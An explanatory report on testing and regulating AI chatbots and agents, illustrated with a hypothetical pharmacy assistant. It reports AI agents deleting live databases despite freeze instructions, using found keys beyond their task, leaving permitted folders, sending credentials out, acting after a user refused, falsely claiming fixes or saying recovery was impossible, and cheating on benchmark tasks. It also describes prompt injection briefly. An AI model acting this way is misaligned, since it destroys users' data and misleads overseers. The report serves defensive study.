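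ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed since October, about 1.35 million of them had such conversations each week. Spending five minutes on each person would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms. This helps explain why OpenAI sends only the most serious cases to its reviewers. Even so, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

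The 0.15% is uncertain because OpenAI has to detect these conversations to count them. If its method wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users, false alarms could account for two thirds of the figure. Missed conversations would make the figure too low. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

### What OpenAI reports about its safeguards

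OpenAI published these estimates together with results for an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. The share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI estimates that this share fell by a similar proportion, 65%, in real use. It does not give the rate before or after, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% of replies or from 1% to 0.35%.

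Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide. That is better evidence than automated scores alone, because a grader and a model from the same company may make the same mistakes. But the clinicians agreed on how to rate only 71% to 77% of the answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Many of these conversations may have no single correct answer for a safeguard to aim for.

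These figures all describe what the model writes, not how often a trigger misses someone in danger. A good reply cannot replace a trigger that is meant to notify a parent or start a human review.

#### Long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations are especially difficult. For its October update, it built a test from long conversations like those in which its models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. It also found that when a user asks for self-harm instructions in a long conversation, the October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, and its safety held up better as the conversations got longer.

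A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 100 replies would have about a 10% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Length can also make each reply riskier. After several hours, the user's messages and the model's own answers make up most of the text the model is continuing, and its standing instructions are only a small part. If the model has already agreed several times with a hopeless view of the user's life, agreeing again is a natural continuation.

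A company that tests its chatbot only with single messages cannot detect this. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The pharmacy could run a similar test by placing its overdose messages after 50 ordinary exchanges about deliveries and prescriptions, then comparing the miss rate with the rate for the same messages sent alone.

#### Notices to parents

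In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents to signs of acute distress if they link their account to their teenager's. A year later, outside tests cast doubt on how well teenagers were protected. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas after extensive testing. A few days later, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the alerts had not reached parents. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT at about the same time.

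An alert works only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, the software recognises the danger, a notice goes out, and the parent reads it in time. If each of these four steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a parent would learn of only 81% of the dangerous conversations. A more accurate classifier would improve only one step, so testing the whole process is more informative than testing the classifier. Such a test is simple to run, with a tester playing the teenager on one account while a colleague waits for the notice on another.

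### An outside test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began to test it. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), examined both the model's advice about how urgently a patient needs care and the banner that should appear when a patient mentions suicide.

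Doctors described 30 imaginary patients in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, which made 60 cases. The researchers varied four details of every case. The patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, did or did not have trouble reaching care, and did or did not repeat a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that the illness was nothing serious. This produced 16 variations of each case and 960 responses in total.

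ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each patient. Three doctors had used published guidelines to set the correct levels, and they agreed closely with one another. The table gives the results for the half of the cases that had a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the illness at home | 128 | 35.2% |
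| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. For patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (65%). The study's abstract gives 35% and 48% directly after the word "failures", but these are the shares of correct responses, not error rates.

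A miss, where the chatbot advises too little care, can do more harm than a false alarm, where it advises too much. Most of the patients advised to seek too much care were told to book an ordinary appointment, and none were sent to an emergency department. That advice wastes doctors' time if millions of people follow it, but a patient whose breathing is failing may die while waiting for the next day's appointment.

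#### How far the 52% applies

The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the model's response identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

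Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. It recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses reduces the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because the researchers did not choose the illnesses in proportion to how often users have them. In these tests, the chatbot recognised emergencies with a familiar description but often missed those where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress.

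Giving the chatbot test results and measurements as well as symptoms reduced the rate of unnecessary care recommendations for the mildest cases from 95% to 34%. For a sore throat, for example, it recommended too much care in 13 of 16 responses when it had only the symptoms, and in none when it also had a negative test for a bacterial infection. In emergencies, the added information did not help. The error rate rose from 47% to 56%, though the difference could be due to chance. Most customers do not have blood results, so the figures for symptoms alone are closer to ordinary use.

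Misleading opinions affected the borderline cases, for which the doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable. They raised the rate of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though most of the changed recommendations were still acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

The test differed from real use in several ways. Each patient sent one complete and orderly message, while real patients leave things out, so the test was probably easier than real use. The chatbot also had to pick a single level, so it could not advise someone to wait until morning but go to hospital if their breathing got worse. This restriction may have made the chatbot look worse. The researchers ran the test between 9 and 11 January 2026, on a small version of GPT-5 that newer models have since surpassed.

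A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three newer chatbots on breathing problems. In the 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5's rate of 8% is far below the 88% for asthma in the Mount Sinai test, but the two tests used different cases and products, so the gap does not measure how much OpenAI has improved.

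#### When the crisis banner appeared

The results for the banner are more worrying. One imaginary patient, a 27-year-old man, had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had considered taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 variations when the message contained only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none after the researchers added normal blood results, although he was in just as much danger.

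The researchers then tested more patients with suicidal thoughts, for a total of 14 cases and 224 responses. The banner appeared in only 4 cases. It did not appear in any of the 160 responses for the other 10.

The banner also appeared less reliably for patients who had a method in mind. It appeared in one of the six cases that described active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in three of the other eight. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as the reverse of what the clinical danger called for. The difference is too small to prove a general tendency with so few cases, but the banner clearly did not become more likely as the danger grew, which is a serious fault in a crisis trigger.

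In both versions of the 27-year-old's case, the chatbot advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors had judged acceptable. Without the banner, he would have had that advice but no crisis line to call the same night. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a separate benchmark of what chatbots write in such cases. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

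Nobody outside OpenAI could tell why the blood results made the banner disappear. Perhaps the classifier scored the whole message, and a paragraph of reassuring results lowered the score. If so, the pharmacy's assistant could easily have the same fault. Its filter might miss six words about an empty box of tablets if it scored the customer's message together with the prescription record and the leaflet.

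The chain can avoid this by having the filter read the customer's words separately. It can also copy the researchers' method and send each overdose message twice, once alone and once with a long, normal prescription record. If the trigger fires only for the message sent alone, the team has found the fault without having to see inside the classifier.

### Safeguards that stay with the product

A test can also miss a safeguard if the tester uses the wrong version of a product. Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services questions that voters commonly type into Google. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could have made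 a voter miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

A third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When asked voting questions in Spanish, the services refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

According to NPR's report on the test in November 2026, Anthropic said Claude's result might be explained by some safeguards being inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which connects other companies' software to the model. The testers said they got comparable results on the web.

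Anthropic's own description supports the first half of its explanation. Anthropic shows the election banner on Claude.ai and adds standing instructions about political neutrality to every conversation there, but neither is part of the model. Claude needs web search to find recent changes to voting rules, and search works only when it is switched on. OpenAI makes comparable additions to ChatGPT, including registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials.

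The testers' web results make it unlikely that missing safeguards caused most of the errors. A banner gives voters a reliable place to check but doesn't correct the answer beside it, so grading only the answers would turn up the same mistakes with or without it. Search should make more difference, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models had searched the web for 92% and 95% of election questions. Even if every answer without a search had been wrong, that would explain an error rate of only 5% to 8%, well below one in three. Claude may therefore have found outdated pages or misread current ones, unless the search tool was missing or the October questions led to fewer searches.

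Anthropic's other results show how a product can do well on one test and badly on another. Its models responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 election requests, half harmful and half legitimate. The test measured whether Claude refused to produce election misinformation and helped with legitimate requests, but not whether it knew facts such as Nevada's registration deadline. Similarly, the pharmacy's trigger could catch every overdose while the assistant gave healthy customers the wrong dose.

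The pharmacy reaches its model through a developer interface, as part of the election test did, so it gets whatever caution the developer has trained into the model. But the "Help is available" banner, Trusted Contact and notices to parents are features of ChatGPT, and customers on the pharmacy's website won't see anything similar unless the chain builds it. The chain's testers should also type their overdose messages into that website, as customers would. If they send the messages straight to the model, they may get an excellent reply and miss that the helpline number doesn't appear on the screen.

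## What stops an AI agent from doing damage?

Customers can ignore a wrong answer from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. If the pharmacy's assistant reorders a cancelled medicine, the parcel may be in the post by the time somebody notices. Content filters don't help much, because an order reads the same whether the prescription is active or cancelled.

A harmful action can also follow from an ordinary request. A customer who types "please sort out my repeats before my holiday" probably wants two or three medicines a week early, but the assistant might order three months' supply of everything on the record. Agents also read text written by strangers, such as web pages and emails, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. The model receives this text together with the company's instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart. Limiting what the agent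 can do protects against both problems, because the limit applies whatever led the agent to attempt the action.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

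The agent could still change the live database, because Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and real customers. SaaStr's team hadn't realised this. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback would not work. But Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

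The agent's messages afterwards described panic and a failure of judgment. A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are weak evidence of what went wrong. The shared database better explains how a mistake during testing could destroy live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. Replit gave each app separate test and live databases and restricted the agent to the test one by default. Developers had to move changes into the live database themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also made data easier to restore, gave the agent access to documentation on rollbacks, and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer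 relations, announced in October that the company would keep deleted databases for seven days.

Separate databases would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did. The planning mode is a weaker safeguard because it protects only people who switch to it, and SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

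The agent needed an access key for the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held live data, and deleting it took nine seconds and appeared to erase its backups too. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them.

Crane wrote this account before Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Crane says every Railway key had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but Railway's website did not make the choice obvious.

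Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The API now has the same delay, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Companies should therefore test every way to trigger a dangerous action, including those that people rarely use.

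### What 547 failure reports show

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, looked for safety failures on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. They collected 16,586 reports from the official pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on whether each report described a safety failure, leaving 789. Human reviewers confirmed 547 of these and rated 326 of the confirmed failures (60%) as high or critical in severity.

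The table shows the three most common kinds of failure and one other that makes recovery harder. A report can count towards more than one row.

| Kind of failure | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 221 | It changed a configuration file after the user had forbidden changes to existing code |
| It destroyed data or code | 134 | It deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
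| It got past an access limit | 100 | It left its permitted folder and edited another project's files |
| It claimed to have done something it had not done | 86 | It reported undoing a change that was still there |

More than 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the most consequential failures come from ordinary tasks, not deliberate misuse. The reports show that an agent can cause severe damage without an attack. But the study defined safety as avoiding unintended harm during ordinary use, so it can't show whether attacks cause more or less damage.

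The reports also can't show how often agents fail, because people don't report tasks that went well and the total number of tasks is therefore unknown. If the 547 failures came from a million tasks, the rate would be about 1 in 1,800; if from a billion, about 1 in 1.8 million. Many users never report a failure, and those who do are more likely to report a dramatic one.

For the same reason, the 65% doesn't prove that fixing bugs is riskier than writing documentation. Programmers may ask for bug fixes more often. The study says that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's autonomy, but its discussion of limitations rules out comparing the risks of different tasks. The pharmacy would have to count all the assistant's orders, as well as the wrong ones, to know how often the assistant fails.

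### Limits outside the model

The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS were both given written rules against what they did. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a warning in an agent's instructions does not remove any of its abilities. The limits below either remove abilities or reduce the damage when something goes wrong.

#### Permissions

An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The pharmacy's ordering tool could accept only a prescription number, with no field for a medicine, strength or address. The assistant then couldn't order anything a doctor hadn't prescribed or send a parcel to a stranger, even if it received a hidden instruction to do so.

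The tool's access key should work only for the logged-in customer and expire when the conversation ends. Ordinary software can add the key after the model has written its request, so the model never has it. In one of the 547 reports, an agent trying to fix an access error searched the user's computer for credentials and sent them to an outside service.

Narrow permissions don't prevent every wrong order. The assistant needs permission to reorder medicines and could use it on a cancelled prescription, so the ordering tool must still check the doctor's own record.

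#### An isolated workspace

An isolated workspace is a separate computer, or a closed-off part of one, that contains only what the agent needs. If the agent deletes everything in it, the company loses only copies. The agent at PocketOS found the key because it could read files that had nothing to do with its task.

The pharmacy could create a new workspace for each conversation, with one customer's record and no general internet access. This would also stop the assistant from showing one customer's medicines to another. The operating system has to enforce the boundary, because the assistant may fail to follow an instruction to stay in one folder, just as it may fail to follow an instruction not to delete data.

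#### Separate test and live data

When the chain's programmers try new versions of the assistant on realistic orders, they should use invented patients and a test ordering tool with no connection to the dispensary, so that a mistake can't send anyone a parcel. Replit now runs test databases on its own equipment and live ones with an outside provider.

PocketOS had a separate test system too, but the agent working there could find a key that also worked on live data. The pharmacy can check for this by trying every key in its test system on the live system, where all of them should fail.

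#### Spending and rate limits

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small test dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. The services should have cost about $30. A limit of $50 a month would have stopped the spending in the first month.

The pharmacy needs limits on orders as well as money. Its software could refuse a second order for the same prescription until the first supply has nearly run out. If the assistant normally places 40 orders an hour across the chain, the software could also pause ordering after 100 in an hour and alert someone. This would limit the damage from a fault that repeated orders endlessly, but it wouldn't catch a single wrong order. The pause might also block legitimate orders just before a public holiday, so a manager should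 be able to raise the limit quickly.

#### Backups and stop controls

A backup is useful only if the agent can't delete it along with the original. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the part of the system that could fail. A pharmacy can restore its list of orders from a backup, but it can't undo the effects of a patient taking the wrong tablets.

A delay is therefore more useful for orders. The dispensary could hold each order for two hours and text the customer a link to cancel it. A delay helps only if people know about it, as Google's 2021 outage showed.

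A stop control lets staff halt the agent. At the pharmacy, it should switch off the ordering tool and hold any orders the dispensary hasn't yet sent. Typing "stop" into the conversation isn't enough. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. Dangerous actions also need a delay or a block, because nobody could have pressed a stop button in time to prevent a nine-second deletion.

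### Does human approval make agents safe?

Many products require a person's approval before the agent takes certain actions. The pharmacy might have a pharmacist approve orders for strong painkillers, medicines for children, and any order that differs from the last one. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend approval for sensitive operations, and SaaStr recommends it for destructive ones.

Approval protects customers only if the person giving it considers each request, and people often don't. Most internet users have accepted a cookie notice without reading it. Al Hasan and Biswas, citing earlier research, write that developers routinely accept plausible-looking code without fully understanding its effects. This supports the concern, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is, because they did not measure it themselves and accepting code isn't quite the same as approving an action.

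Suppose a pharmacist has to approve all of an AI assistant's 400 orders a day, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. A wrong order appears about every two and a half days. The pharmacist could get into the habit of approving orders without looking, because doing so would be right 99.9% of the time.

Asking pharmacists to review fewer orders can help. If the software sends a pharmacist only the most unusual 5% of orders, and these include 80% of the wrong ones, the pharmacist sees 20 orders a day, of which about 1 in 60 is wrong. That leaves time to read each one carefully. But nobody reviews the other 20% of wrong orders, so the chain still needs the ordering tool's own checks. The chain can also test pharmacists' attention by inserting deliberate errors, as it could with draft answers.

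Even a careful pharmacist can make a bad decision if the request is misleading. In one of the 547 reports, an agent said a comparison of the files showed no changes, although a forbidden change was still there. The pharmacy shouldn't let the assistant describe its own orders for approval. Instead, ordinary software should fill in the approval screen from the order and the doctor's record, and highlight differences such as a dose that has doubled since last month.

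When a person refuses an action, the system also has to prevent it. Another user in the study was building a filter for offensive usernames, which needed a list of offensive words. The agent asked to change the file, the user selected "NO", and the agent deleted the code anyway. Jarmak distinguishes between a review that only records a refusal and one that controls whether the action can happen. At the pharmacy, the dispensary's software should not print a delivery label until the approval system has confirmed the order.

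Human approval can make an agent safer when requests are few and clear and the agent can't proceed without approval. It can't make up for giving an agent too many permissions, because the person approving requests would have to catch every misuse of them.

### Automatic checks before each action

Software can check every action, including those that no person reviews. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in 580 scenarios from six domains: customer service, email, calendars, business data, finance and internal company information. In one scenario, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days, and the agent must look up the customer and the date before fetching the list. The tools returned prepared responses instead of acting on real systems. In 182 scenarios, the responses contained problems such as errors, missing data or hidden instructions.

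An agent succeeded only if both its actions and its final answer were correct. The best combination of model and agent software scored 74.8%. With that model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly half of the failures in the agent's actions were missing steps, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. At the pharmacy, the equivalent would be placing an order without checking whether the doctor had cancelled the prescription.

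Naik and colleagues added three guardrails that checked, before each action, whether its details were valid, whether the agent had skipped a necessary step, and whether the action was relevant. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could retry up to twice. If the second retry also failed, the software blocked the action and alerted a person.

The guardrails raised the number of scenarios Claude Opus 4.5 completed from 429 to 457 out of 580, or from 74% to 79%. With them, the model completed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them, and failed only 2 of the 429 it had completed. The guardrails required extra calls to a language model before each action. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised the model's score by only 0.4 percentage points.

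The guardrails still left 121 of the original 151 failures. The benchmark measures whether the agent completed its task correctly, not how much harm it caused, and some failures would only have given the user an incomplete list. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the test. The researchers used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to create the scenarios, judge the results and run the guardrails, so the guardrails and the judge may miss the same failures. They also designed the guardrails around failures common in this benchmark, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere.

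This kind of check is most useful to the pharmacy when the necessary steps vary between requests. The chain already knows that every order requires looking at the doctor's record, so it can program that step into the ordering tool instead of relying on a second model to notice when it is missing.

### How much the choice of model matters

Some models cheat on tasks far more often than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 toting the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished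 without reporting the deletion.

The table shows five of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
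| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is 78 times the lowest. The rates for Google's two models also differ almost eightfold, so the pharmacy can't choose by developer alone. It also can't assume that its own rate would match the table, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but 34% of those in peralice's one-task experiment.

The chain should therefore compare models on its own work. It could ask each one to clear a backlog of 200 invented reorder requests in the test system, including some for cancelled prescriptions. A model might cheat by marking every request as complete without placing the orders, or by using a different prescription when the tool rejects the first. If the best model cheated on only 0.8% of tasks, it would still cheat about three times a day at 400 tasks a day, so the ordering tool would still have to refuse cancelled prescriptions.

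## What does the law require before and after release?

The pharmacy chain could set a limit of 10 missed messages in 1,000 for its overdose trigger, or launch without testing the trigger. Whether the law requires the test depends on where its customers live and what the assistant does for them. The EU's AI Act will require such tests for some products, but not before December 2027. In the United States, state laws cover companion chatbots and the largest model developers. A customer who is harmed may also be able to sue.

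### High-risk products under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that launches a system under its own name. The pharmacy chain would be the provider of its assistant even though another company trained the model.

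Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including sorting job applications, grading students, scoring people's credit and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons and register the system.

Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. This applies only if the AI is the product or a safety component of it, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property.

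The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the definition of a safety component with household heating. Software that tunes a gas boiler's flame to save energy counts as one if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on does not, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. The guidelines are still a draft, but a July 2026 amendment put a similar distinction into the Act.

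### What the provider has to do

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use and estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse does not require bad intent. For example, a customer might ask the pharmacy's assistant how many of their own tablets to give their dog, which the chain did not intend but could easily have predicted.

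The Act also ranks the remedies. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add safeguards against the risks it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The chain therefore couldn't rely on small print about checking doses with a pharmacist if it could have removed the danger through design.

Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. The limit of 10 misses in 1,000 is one such threshold. The Act sets no numbers, and Article 9 does not prescribe FMEA, STPA or any other method. Article 9 does require the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition matters because small risks add up. If ten hazards each injure one customer in a million, together they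 injure about one in 100,000.

Letting providers set the numbers makes sense for a law that covers both exam software and surgical robots, but it also lets a company choose a lenient threshold. Technical standards should narrow that freedom, but most do not exist yet. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

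Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The system in the earlier example, where a pharmacist may cancel orders but has no screen that shows them, would fail this requirement. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, though awareness alone probably won't keep a pharmacist alert through 400 approvals a day.

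Article 15 requires the product to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions. The system must also withstand faults and attacks, such as inputs designed to make the model err. A backup or a fail-safe can help meet this requirement. For example, an ordering tool can be designed to send nothing when it can't reach the doctor's record.

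After release, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its product, as appropriate, if it has reason to believe the product breaks the rules. It must also keep the product's logs for at least six months in most cases, and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health.

The Act also addresses the problem that neither the model developer nor the product company sees the whole product. The provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If a company turns another provider's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, that provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider can avoid this second duty by clearly specifying, for instance in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into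 a high-risk one. The company then has to find the failure modes itself.

### When the EU rules apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a set of amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments cite late standards and slow preparations in member states as reasons.

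Two other rules already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

The ban comes close to a legal duty to build guardrails. It covers systems made to produce such images. It also covers any system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The European Parliament and Council list examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a company that makes an image generator also needs test results showing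 that its safeguards work.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California State Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish its details. In effect, the protocol is a condition of release, although the operator writes it.

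From July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports include the number of crisis referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That number is hard to interpret without the number of misses, meaning users in danger who got no referral. A company that reports 500 referrals may have had 510 users in danger or 5,000. The state would learn more from a required miss rate, given how often ChatGPT Health's crisis banner failed to appear in the Mount Sinai test. People injured by a violation can sue, according to Plural Policy (2025), a service that tracks legislation.

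New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since November 2025. It too requires a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a referral to crisis services. Operators must tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. California requires the general notice only where a reasonable person could be misled. New York's attorney general enforces the state's law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

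Both laws exempt customer-service chatbots. California's definition also excludes chatbots for business operations, according to the technology site Built In. The pharmacy's assistant would probably be exempt, even though its customers may be more likely than most to mention an overdose. But the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that SB 243 could cover some chatbots not designed purely for social use. An assistant that remembered lonely customers and asked after them each week might lose its exemption.

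### Rules for the largest model developers

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators.

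Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require the state's approval before a release, and the pharmacy could not use it to find out whether a model gets children's doses right.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it doesn't require government approval for a release. Like SB 53, the framework concerns the models, not the products that other companies build on them.

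### Which duties would the pharmacy have?

The chain's duties depend mostly on what it allows the assistant to do. The table applies if the chain has customers in the EU, California and New York.

| What the assistant does | Likely duties under these laws |
|---|---|
| Talks to customers | Tell EU customers that it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Reorders medicine that a doctor has prescribed | Probably no high-risk duties, because this is mostly administrative |
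| Works out a dose for a particular patient | Possibly those for a medical device, with the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Decides which patients need emergency care first | Possibly the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, from December 2027 |
| Remembers customers and keeps them company | Possibly a crisis protocol in California and New York, already in force |

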